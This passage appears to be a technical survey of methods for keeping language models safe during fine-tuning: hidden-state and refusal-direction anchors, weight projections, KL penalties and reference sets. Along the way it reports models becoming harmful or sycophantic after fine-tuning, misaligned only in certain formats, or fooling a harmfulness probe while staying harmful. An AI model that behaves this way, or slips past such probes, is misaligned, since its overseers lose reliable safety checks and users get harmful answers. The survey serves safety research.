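| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Drift in hidden states | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Lisa | Distance moved by the weights | 52.5% | 73.5 |
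| DeepAlign | Probabilities of output tokens | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | Final hidden states on the anchors | 5.7% | 78.2 |

A single anchor worked almost as well as eight. In three runs with randomly chosen anchors, one prompt cut harmful responses from 67.8% to about 6% after training on film reviews. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a related result: one safety example was enough to restore the safety of a model already damaged by harmful fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the gradient for improving safety is low-rank, meaning it lies mostly in a few directions.

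Lu and colleagues explain the single-anchor result by measuring distances between final hidden states. Harmful requests that the model had not trained on lay at an average squared distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. Holding the anchor in place therefore tends to hold nearby representations in place too.

But the anchors, the harmful training examples and the test requests were separate samples from one dataset, BeaverTails. The experiment therefore shows that protection extends to new requests similar to those in training, but not whether a Hindi request or an instruction to a software agent would also land near the anchor. The safety measure also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

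Another limitation is that the penalty fixes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which determines only the first token of the response. A response that begins with "I cannot" usually ends in a refusal, which may be why this is enough in ordinary tests. But the penalty doesn't directly control what the model would write if an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address jailbreaks used after training.

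### Harmful behaviour with little overall drift

Vaccine and similar methods assume that a model stays safe if its hidden states stay close to those of the starting model. Lu and colleagues tested this by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its hidden states could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless training moved the hidden states further, so a developer who used total drift to measure safety would have rated the harmful model as safer.

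Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why anchoring hidden states on a reference set leaves other inputs free. Take a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. For small changes, and leaving out the layer's nonlinear step, its output changes by

$$\Delta y \approx W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

The first term comes from changes in the layer's input and the second from changes in its weights. Anchoring can keep Δh near zero on the reference prompts. But on a new prompt with input h′, the weight change contributes ΔW h′, which the penalty does not limit.

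If the penalty also keeps the layer's output fixed on the reference prompts, then ΔW h₀ is zero for each of them. This is the two-weight model with more dimensions. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so eight anchors can fix a linear layer's behaviour in at most eight of 4,096 directions. The penalty can still work well if most harmful requests lie close to those directions, as the BeaverTails requests apparently did.

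Peng and colleagues conclude that developers should constrain hidden states and weights together. Their method penalizes changes in features that are active when the model refuses harmful prompts. It also removes the part of each weight update that would change a layer's output on such prompts. Averaged over three tasks, the method reduced harmful responses on Llama-2-7B from 52.5% to 10.8%. Each constraint also worked fairly well alone. Both are built from harmful prompts, though, so combining them constrains more of the model without covering a wider range of inputs.

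### Holding the refusal direction in place

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, propose a lighter constraint called ProCon. They had found that the refusal direction turns during ordinary fine-tuning, most sharply in the first pass over the data, and suspected that this was one cause of lost safety. ProCon records the projection of each hidden state onto the original refusal direction, for every token of the training answers and at every layer. It then penalizes changes in those projections:

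$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \lvert r \cdot h_\theta - r \cdot h_0 \rvert$$

The rest of the hidden state remains free to change. A penalty weight α of 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training improved safety with little effect on task performance, while an α of 1 or 2 improved safety further but hindered learning. Du and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up, which applies the strong penalty first and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning.

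The penalty uses the task data, which are normally harmless, and Du and colleagues argue that such narrow data weaken it. Harmless prompts all lie on one side of the refusal direction, where, they argue, the model's output is relatively insensitive to movement along that direction. The Fisher information along it is then small, so the penalty does little to resist change. They therefore add 1,000 safety examples so that the training data lie on both sides.

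They trained three chat models on reasoning problems and general instructions, then tested them with plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The table shows average attack success.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| ProCon, constant penalty | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
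| ProCon, warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| ProCon, warm-up, 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The safety examples made the largest difference on Llama-3, where the ProCon penalty alone had left attack success at 37.9%. On Llama-2, however, the examples alone worked less well than the penalty alone, leaving attack success at 35.3%.

These results are weaker evidence for the Fisher argument than for the method. Safety examples also teach refusal directly, through the ordinary task loss, so attack success could fall even if the argument were wrong. Attack success is also a crude measure, because it counts an attack as a failure whenever the response contains one of a list of harmless phrases. On Llama-2 with the warm-up, adding safety examples lowered attack success, but the average harmfulness score GPT-4o assigned rose slightly, from 1.39 to 1.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. On Llama-3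 that score fell from 2.36 to 1.36, so the evidence of a benefit is stronger there.

### Code, finance and medicine

The best layers to anchor may depend on the task. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that safety damage was concentrated in layers 28 to 32 after training on code or finance, but in layers 18 to 22 after training on medicine. The damage appeared within the first 50 to 250 steps. The paper's method, SAFT, repeatedly searches for a small disturbance that pushes the model's outputs as far as possible from those of a frozen safe model, and trains the model to resist it. It also uses a penalty called RepAnchor to limit drift in hidden states, with greater weight on the layers that drift most.

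The task data were entirely harmless, which makes this a useful test of methods designed for poisoned data. Several of them made safety worse.

| Method | Attack success after medical training | After finance training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0% | 2.0% |

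Before fine-tuning, attack success was 4.5%. After training on code, SAFT with RepAnchor gave 2.5%.

Vaccine strengthens a model by disturbing its internal representations in the direction that most increases the training loss. According to the paper, when the data contains no harmful examples, this pushes the representations toward harmful behaviour. SAP relies on a detector trained on harmful examples. The detector never activates on harmless data, so SAP's adjustments become arbitrary. The Vaccine result resembles displacement, but it doesn't show that reference sets cause displacement, because Vaccine doesn't hold behaviour fixed on a reference set.

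The hidden states showed little sign of the damage. Their average similarity to the original model's hidden states stayed above 0.988 on centered kernel alignment, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

### When preserved geometry fails to predict safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the refusal direction in the replay experiments described earlier, at layer 16 of Mistral and layer 12 of Llama. They used cosine similarity to compare it with the refusal direction in the starting model.

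| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: attack success | Llama: cosine | Llama: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Combined | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, distillation rotated the refusal direction by only about 13 degrees, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Supervised replay rotated it by 44 degrees and almost eliminated successful attacks, while training without replay rotated it by 43 degrees and made the model more dangerous. These last two were the safest and least safe Mistral models, and a developer who monitored only the cosine between the original and new refusal directions could not have told them apart.

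Distillation's result partly reflects how unsafe Mistral was to begin with. The combined method's result is harder to reconcile with using geometry as a safety measure, because it preserved the direction almost as well as distillation did, yet its attack success rate was 40 points lower.

Supervised replay may also change how a model refuses. In a test with 60 prompts, removing the refusal direction from the starting Llama model eliminated 69% of its refusals. After supervised replay, removing a newly extracted refusal direction eliminated only 6%, so most refusals evidently no longer depended on that direction. They may depend on another direction or layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model.

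Conversely, a model can keep representing harm internally after it stops refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studied a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse even when an attacker has already written the start of a harmful answer. Fifty training steps on Alpaca cut its refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the attacker's text was 100 tokens long. A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, could still identify the harmful cases. Anchoring the signal such a probe detects would therefore not have been enough to preserve refusals.

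A model can improve on an internal safety measure without behaving better. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, researchers trained two models to lower the score that a harmfulness probe gave their responses. One was a Llama model whose refusal behaviour they had removed, and the other an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but harmfulness as scored by a separate judge remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, the hidden states had crossed the probe's boundary while the harmful behaviour remained.

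Refitting the probe after every training step solved much of this problem. Harmfulness fell substantially, and newly trained probes could still detect harmful content in the final models. But the responses were often odd. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, so a low harmfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses.

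ProCon also measures hidden states against a direction fixed before training, so its measurements could become outdated in the same way. The risk is probably smaller, because ProCon trains the model to keep its projections constant rather than to lower them. A developer can check for this by extracting the direction again after training, as Du and colleagues did, and by testing behaviour separately.

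### Using a weight difference in place of examples

Many developers release both a base model and a safety-trained version of it. Subtracting the base weights from the safety-trained ones gives an alignment direction, which another developer can use as an anchor without collecting any prompts.

Safe LoRA, introduced by Hsu and colleagues in 2024, applies this idea to each weight matrix after fine-tuning. If V is the difference between the safety-trained and base matrices, the method calculates

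$$P = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where ‖V‖ with subscript F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It then compares each fine-tuning update ΔW with PΔW, its projection onto the alignment direction. If the cosine between them is no higher than a threshold τ, the method replaces the update with its projection.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA on their models trained without replay. At τ = 0.5, it reduced Llama's attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the starting 5.8%, while refusals of hard harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, attack success was 72.4%, slightly higher than the 69.6% without it. The threshold matters a great deal, since raising τ to 1.0 in one task order lowered Mistral's attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%. They did not tune the threshold for each model or measure task performance, so the results are limited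 evidence of how well Safe LoRA can perform.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar constraint during training. They split each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and penalize the squared size of the perpendicular part. If the alignment direction is (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4), the penalty is λ × 4², or 16λ. Their reason is that models are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Making Llama-2 unsafe took a change 13 times larger along the alignment direction than along a harmful one, and for Gemma-2 the ratio was 67.

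When 10% of the training data was harmful, AsFT reduced harmful responses on Llama-2 from 35.5% to 6.9%, averaged over four tasks, compared with 14.5% for Safe LoRA. The result may depend heavily on the setup. For models trained on film reviews with the same share of harmful data, Yang and colleagues measured 6.0% harmful responses with AsFT, while Peng and colleagues measured 39.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning also led to more harmful responses in Peng and colleagues' study, at 78.9% against 48.0%, and they were testing AsFT as a rival to their own method.

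Yang and colleagues also report that harmful updates are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But in a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, and random updates had a cosine of only 0.0085. The part of an update that AsFT penalizes may therefore include most of what the model learns from harmless data too. Some of AsFT's benefit could come from limiting how far the weights move in general.

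Blocking only the directions known to be harmful is unlikely to be enough. Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while confining its updates to a very small random subspace, and harmful behaviour returned in every trial. Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

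### Staying close to the starting weights

A simpler option is to keep the new weights near the old ones. Kim and colleagues do this with an exponential moving average, which they update at every step:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The average starts from the initial weights and needs no safety data. The table shows attack success after training on Dolly. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains disguised ones.

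| Model | AdvBench: ordinary / averaged | WildJailbreak: ordinary / averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 16.0% / 2.5% | 57.5% / 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% / 3.1% | 83.1% / 70.6% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% / 1.5% | 80.0% / 49.4% |

Averaging almost eliminated successful plain attacks but left many jailbreaks working. The comparison omits the starting models, so it doesn't show how many of those jailbreaks would have worked before fine-tuning.

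It is also unclear how much the method depends on the starting weights. Of the settings Kim and colleagues compared, η = 0.25 gave the best balance. The starting weights' direct share of the average is multiplied by η at each step, so at this setting it falls below one in a million after ten steps, and the benefit may come mainly from smoother updates. A plain penalty on squared distance from the starting weights barely helped, lowering attack success from 16.0% to 14.4% after training on Dolly and leaving it at 18.5% after training on Alpaca. However, models whose weights had moved further tended to be less safe, and the weight anchor tested by Latif and colleagues reduced unsafe responses.

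### What an example-free anchor still leaves out

Methods that use the weight difference between a base model and its safety-trained version need no reference set, but they depend on the data that the original developer used for safety training. If those data contained few examples of resisting flattery, the weight difference may capture little of that behavior, and a downstream developer usually can't inspect the data to find out. The difference also includes everything else that changed between the models, such as tone, formatting and over-refusal, so an anchor may preserve unwanted behaviors.

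The refusal direction has a narrower source, a comparison of harmful requests with harmless ones, which doesn't test whether answers are true. A model may therefore invent evidence for a customer's theory or praise a poor business plan without any change along this direction. The ETH Zurich paper also cites evidence that, even within the subject of harm, models represent harmfulness separately from refusal and use different directions for different kinds of risk.

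The same paper used separate probes to improve honesty. These were trained on honest and dishonest answers and applied to 16 layers of Qwen3-14B, whereas the harmfulness probes read a single layer. The model's honesty score on a test that pressures it to lie rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. The experiment did not test whether the harmfulness probes would also have improved honesty, but it shows that protecting honesty this way requires someone to collect examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and decide which kinds to include.

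Anchoring all the weights requires a weaker assumption about which behaviours matter and may protect more of them. Kim and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Llama-2 scored 32.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.4% with averaging. Safe LoRA, whose anchor comes from alignment training, has done poorly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

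## How far protection spreads from the examples in the set

Safe LoRA's poor result on sycophancy comes from experiments that deliberately gave every method too little safety data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that teaches an unwanted general lesson. They supplied a small reference set that left out many of the situations where the lesson would show up. In the two main experiments, the set was less than a quarter the size of the task data. Most developers are in a similar position because they have few safety examples and can't foresee every use of the model.

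### Bad medical advice and 300 general examples

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The aim was to produce a model that gives bad advice on medical questions and stays aligned everywhere else. This stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. The reference set held about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

GPT-4.1-nano scored each answer from 0 to 100. Since the starting model never scored below 80, Azarbal and colleagues counted anything lower as misaligned. This is much stricter than Kaczér and colleagues' cut-off of 30, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

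| Method | How it uses the reference set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the examples to the task data | General alignment slightly lower than without them |
| Up-weighting | Counts the loss on the examples more heavily | Better general alignment, weaker task learning |
| KL penalty | Penalizes changed output probabilities on the examples | Among the two best trade-offs |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | Trains the model to favour the better of two answers | Among the two best trade-offs |
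| Representation constraint | Penalizes changed hidden states at every layer | Behind KL and DPO |
| Safe LoRA | Doesn't use it | Worse than the other methods shown |

Every method had a trade-off between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced it. Results varied little between runs. A separate group that used the same medical data also found that KL worked better than mixing, so this part of the ranking is fairly trustworthy.

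General alignment ended up lower when the reference set was mixed in than without it, which is consistent with displacement but may instead be due to the examples themselves. They came from a preference dataset, in which the "good" answer only has to be better than the one it is paired with, and the researchers later said that some of the preferred answers were not very aligned on their own. Training on those answers would directly teach slightly worse behaviour, as BeaverTails did in the replay experiments. Other alignment datasets did not lower alignment this way, which also suggests that the examples were the cause.

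Up-weighting has a different cost, closest to overreach. Its lesson reached the medical questions, where the experiment called for bad advice.

Mixing in a more diverse safety dataset, with more unique examples than the original's 221, worked better than mixing in the original. The two sets differed in size, variety and answer quality, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Variety alone may have a modest effect. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added 150 safety examples to Alpaca. The attack success rate was 23.4% when the examples were spread evenly over harm categories and 27.4% when they were chosen at random from the same pool.

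### Whether KL is more than extra examples

One reader of *Selective Generalization* was surprised by the gap between using a KL penalty and mixing in alignment data. The reader argued that if the stored answers were sampled from the starting model, a KL penalty would amount to raising the share of alignment data. This is consistent with the earlier result that replaying a model's own unedited samples is a form of distillation.

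The reply was that the stored answers did not come from the model. Mixing them into training therefore taught the model the dataset's habits, while the KL penalty used the same examples to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers sampled from the starting model.

That resolves most of the objection, but the penalty in this study differed from replay in two other ways. It put the fine-tuned model first, so it penalised new behaviour more heavily than replay would. It also used the probabilities of all possible tokens, not only the probability of the token in the stored answer.

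Nobody seems to have run the proposed repeat, though two other studies are relevant. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 2 million weights, on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Replaying examples the model generated itself eliminated forgetting, but those examples looked exactly like the old training data, so coverage was essentially complete.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closer to testing the objection. AI agents searched for ways to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B under different restrictions. When they could change only the training data, including data the model wrote, their best method scored 4.5%, where higher is better. Allowing a KL term against a frozen copy of the model raised the best score to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run,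 and the agents were repairing an existing fault rather than preserving good behaviour. Still, the gap between the first two scores is large enough to suggest that the KL term has a benefit that self-generated examples alone don't provide.

### Sycophancy learned from correct arithmetic

The second experiment used harmless task data. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answer was always right, so the model's response in those examples was always to agree.

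Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which were absent from the training data. It also made the model sycophantic. Azarbal and colleagues measured how often the model confirmed a false claim even though it could answer correctly when asked directly. This rate rose for greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. It rose more for the mathematical topics than for capital cities or medical advice.

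The reference set contained only corrections of users who were wrong about capital cities. A KL penalty and a constraint on hidden states both looked promising, but gradient projection gave the best trade-off. Gradient projection works like A-GEM, except that it adjusts every task update, not just those that conflict with the reference set. The 95% intervals over six training seeds were wide, even for models trained on the task data alone, so this ranking is much less certain than the one for medical advice.

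The researchers then varied the subject of the corrections. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. A model can satisfy both the task data and a set of corrections about capital cities by agreeing with users about mathematics and correcting them about geography.

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that narrow data may mainly protect categories close to it in meaning, and that this semantic distance helps predict whether an intervention will succeed. They call the evidence anecdotal. The successful case is also weak evidence for spillover, because the corrections about divisors cover the same questions they protected. Those corrections also remove the flaw in the task data by showing the model that users can be wrong about divisors. The experiment is convincing evidence that coverage works, but weaker evidence of how protection fades with distance.

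A set made entirely of corrections could also cause overreach, which would be worth checking for. A model could learn to contradict users about capital cities even when they are right, and a test with only false claims would not detect this.

### A model that labels points by colour

The third experiment uses a toy problem to isolate the effect of distance. Gemma-2-2b-it receives a point in a square and a trigger word, and must answer with a colour. The triggers fall into seven categories of 15 strings each: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods and random strings such as "kf4w6ec".

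All the word categories follow one rule, which gives orange or green depending on where the point lies. Random strings follow a different rule, which gives green or blue. The starting model, trained on 12 triggers per category with 20 points each, scored 100% on new points and on triggers it had not seen.

Azarbal and colleagues then changed the rule for positive emotions only, using nine triggers with 20 points each. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy in every other category fell to zero. It was probably applying the new rule everywhere, because a model that had only forgotten the old rules would guess among the three colours and be right about a third of the time. Similarly, a model trained on bad medical advice may become misaligned in general.

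The first repair added a single trigger from one other category, again with 20 points, which brought the reference set to 10% of the training data. The model gave the right colours for the added trigger and kept the new rule for positive emotions, but it usually failed on other triggers from the same category and on the remaining categories. A developer who monitored only the reference set would have seen perfect accuracy and missed these failures.

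With five triggers from one category, or 36% of the data, protection began to spread.

| Source of the added triggers | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random strings | One trigger recovered much of the lost accuracy on unseen triggers |
| Objects, foods, actions, animals | Needed more triggers, after which accuracy rose in other categories too |
| Negative emotions | Slow improvement within the category, and little in others |

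The researchers explain the order by distance from positive emotions, with random strings furthest away and negative emotions closest. But this explanation seems to conflict with the sycophancy experiment, in which the closest data protected best.

### Two distances instead of one

The conflict largely disappears when we distinguish between two distances. In the sycophancy experiment, the result depended on how close the reference data were to the questions needing protection. In the toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues measured how close the reference data were to the task data.

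A linear model shows why the two have opposite effects. Let t be the task input, r the reference input and p an input that needs protection, all vectors of length 1, and measure similarity by the dot product. Suppose that training changes the task output by 1 while holding the reference output fixed. The smallest change in the weights that achieves this changes the output for p by

$$\frac{p\cdot t-(p\cdot r)(r\cdot t)}{1-(r\cdot t)^2}$$

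Without the reference input, the change would be p·t. The formula reproduces the displacement in the two-weight model, where p·r is 0, the other two similarities are both 0.71, and the reference input doubles the change from 0.71 to 1.41. The next table applies the formula to invented similarities that roughly match the toy's categories, with positive emotions as the task.

| Reference example | Input to protect | r·t | p·r | Change without the set | Change with the set |
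|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Another random string | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Negative emotion | Another negative emotion | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Animal | Food | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | Food | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Random string | Food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A reference example protects inputs close to it, but less well if it is also close to the task data, because the model must then respond differently to inputs it represents in nearly the same way. This fits the slow recovery of negative emotions and the spillover from animals to foods. It also fits the quick recovery from one random string, if most of the unseen triggers that recovered were other random strings. If foods and animals recovered just as quickly, the linear account fails there, because it predicts that random strings will spill over to them least.

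The random strings differ from the other categories in training history as well as meaning. They had their own colour rule from the start, so the starting model had to tell them apart from words, but it didn't have to distinguish foods from emotions. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that this kind of history matters in image classifiers. Training a network only to tell ships from trucks did not push it to represent animals differently from objects, but training it on both animals and objects did. Forgetting was worst when the network's representations of two tasks were moderately similar. Giving foods the second colour rule in place of random strings would show whether meaning or training history explains the toy result.

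Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, offer some evidence for the effect of the second distance in a realistic setting. They did the safety training of Llama-2-7B themselves, using 5,000 examples chosen to be either similar or dissimilar to the later task data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness score was 44.7% for the model trained on similar examples and 39.7% for the one trained on dissimilar examples. When some safety examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data, the scores were 27.7% and 17.3%. Safety training was harder to preserve in these tests when its examples were similar to the task data. The effect was not consistent, though, and slightly reversed after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples without added safety data.

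### Measuring distance before training

Similarity of subject is not a reliable measure of distance for developers choosing examples. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from one cell and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same kind of request on another subject than to another kind of request on the same subject. A reference set that covers fifty harmful subjects, all in the form of requests for instructions, may therefore be narrower than the number of subjects suggests.

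The sycophancy experiment doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Users who propose a capital city and users who propose a divisor are making the same kind of request, yet corrections about one did not protect the other. The experiments differ in many ways, including model size, and damage need not spread in the same way as protection.

Similarity inside the model may be more informative. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests in one domain and measured refusals in six others. Before training, they compared the domains' hidden states at layer 5 of Mistral-7B. Cybersecurity overlapped mainly with a domain labelled safety, which overlapped with all the others. Removing cybersecurity refusals lowered the refusal score for safety from 94 to 64, but the score for bias only from 96.5 to 94.5. Removing safety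 refusals lowered scores much more widely.

| Domain on Mistral-7B | Starting model | Safety refusals removed | With refusals from the other domains added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

The overlap predicted the damage fairly well, but two interventions are too few to establish a rule. Covering a domain also did not guarantee full recovery. The added data included refusals from all four domains in the table, but the last column shows that only cybersecurity recovered fully.

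The largest study of the question found almost no relationship between a document's similarity to the fine-tuning task and how much the model forgot it. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its original training data. On the one-billion-parameter model, the correlation between this forgetting and task-document similarity was −0.05 for wording, 0.02 for hidden representations and 0.06 for gradients. The gradient result is a problem for the linear account, which predicts that forgetting spreads through overlapping gradients.

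Forgetting after earlier fine-tuning tasks did help predict what a model would forget after a new one. Jin and Ren tested a newly fine-tuned model on just 30 documents, then used the pattern from earlier tasks to estimate forgetting on the rest. Replaying the documents with the highest estimates reduced forgetting significantly more than replaying random ones. The study measured text prediction, but the approach could also work for refusals. A developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could record which strata regress each time, and rely on that record more than on a judgement of which subjects seem related.

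### Where protection has spread widely

Some studies report far more spillover than *Selective Generalization* does, and many of them repair a model after the harmful training has ended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, with four examples per step, its misalignment was down to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any cell of their grid brought misalignment close to zero, whichever kind of request had caused it.

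Repair is easier than prevention because the harmful task data are no longer pushing the model away from good behaviour, and the repair doesn't have to preserve what the task taught. Repair can also be less complete than it appears. The GPT-4o model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code, so the more distant examples suppressed the general misalignment more than the insecure coding it came from.

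The response-length effect reported in *An Emergent Mirage* also casts doubt on how long such repairs last. A realigned Qwen2.5-14B at first seemed immune to further training on risky financial advice, but it could become misaligned again once the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

Evidence of spillover during training is more limited. Kaczér and colleagues found that the harmless examples they selected also protected a domain they had not used in the selection. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training in high-resource languages alone, attacks on Gemma-2-9B succeeded 1.2% of the time on a multilingual test. After the same training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 5.9% of the time on that test and 23.4% on a second multilingual test, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

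*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), shows the broadest spillover. The team mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without those data. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) outside health, and training without health or science examples still improved health results.

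Each of these examples rewards a general trait in a realistic situation, whereas a model can learn the stored refusals in a typical reference set as responses to certain kinds of request. That may be why the examples affect behavior in a wider range of situations. However, the study did not compare them directly with stored refusals, and it aimed to improve the model rather than prevent regression.

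Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would survive later training on bad medical advice. Compared with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, the model with trait training was only somewhat more resistant on health questions but far more resistant elsewhere. Some of that resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

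## Regressions that appear only in particular contexts, formats or languages

The sycophancy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues showed that a model can learn good behaviour on one subject and keep bad behaviour on another. A model's behaviour can also differ by format or setting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give good answers in standard tests but harmful ones when a prompt resembles the bad part of their training data.

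### Poisonous recipes and insecure code

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. They then asked each model eight general questions in two versions, one neutral and one with a maritime theme, and sampled 100 answers to each.

With 20% fish recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the neutral questions. For three of the maritime versions, the reported rates were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%, the highest for a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original's, so that test would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to maritime prompts, and it gave some misaligned answers to neutral questions even with 10% fish recipes.

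A second experiment mixed the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' study with ordinary helpful chat. The researchers asked the same eight general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
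| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making chat a tenth of the data was enough for GPT-4o to look safe on plain questions. Raising chat's share to four-fifths lowered the rate in the code format by less than three points.

Chat examples reduced misalignment much more when they came after the insecure code instead of alongside it. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples gave misaligned answers in the code format 0.41% of the time, or about 10 times in 2,400, while the original model gave none. This fits the earlier finding that misalignment is easier to repair than to prevent.

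### Why the model separates contexts

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the training loss by changing both the model's general tendencies and those tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template. Good chat examples counteract the general change but may not undo the changes tied to prompt features.

A linear model with three weights shows how this can happen. Its output is g for every prompt, plus f if the prompt has code formatting, plus t if it asks for a program. An output of 0 means good behaviour and 1 means bad behaviour, and all three weights start at 0. The insecure-code prompts have code formatting and ask for a program, so training on them pushes g + f + t to 1. Gradient descent divides the change equally among the weights it is free to move.

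| Training data | g, f, t | General question in chat | General question in code format | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Insecure code and good chat | 0, ½, ½ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, with good answers in code format | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

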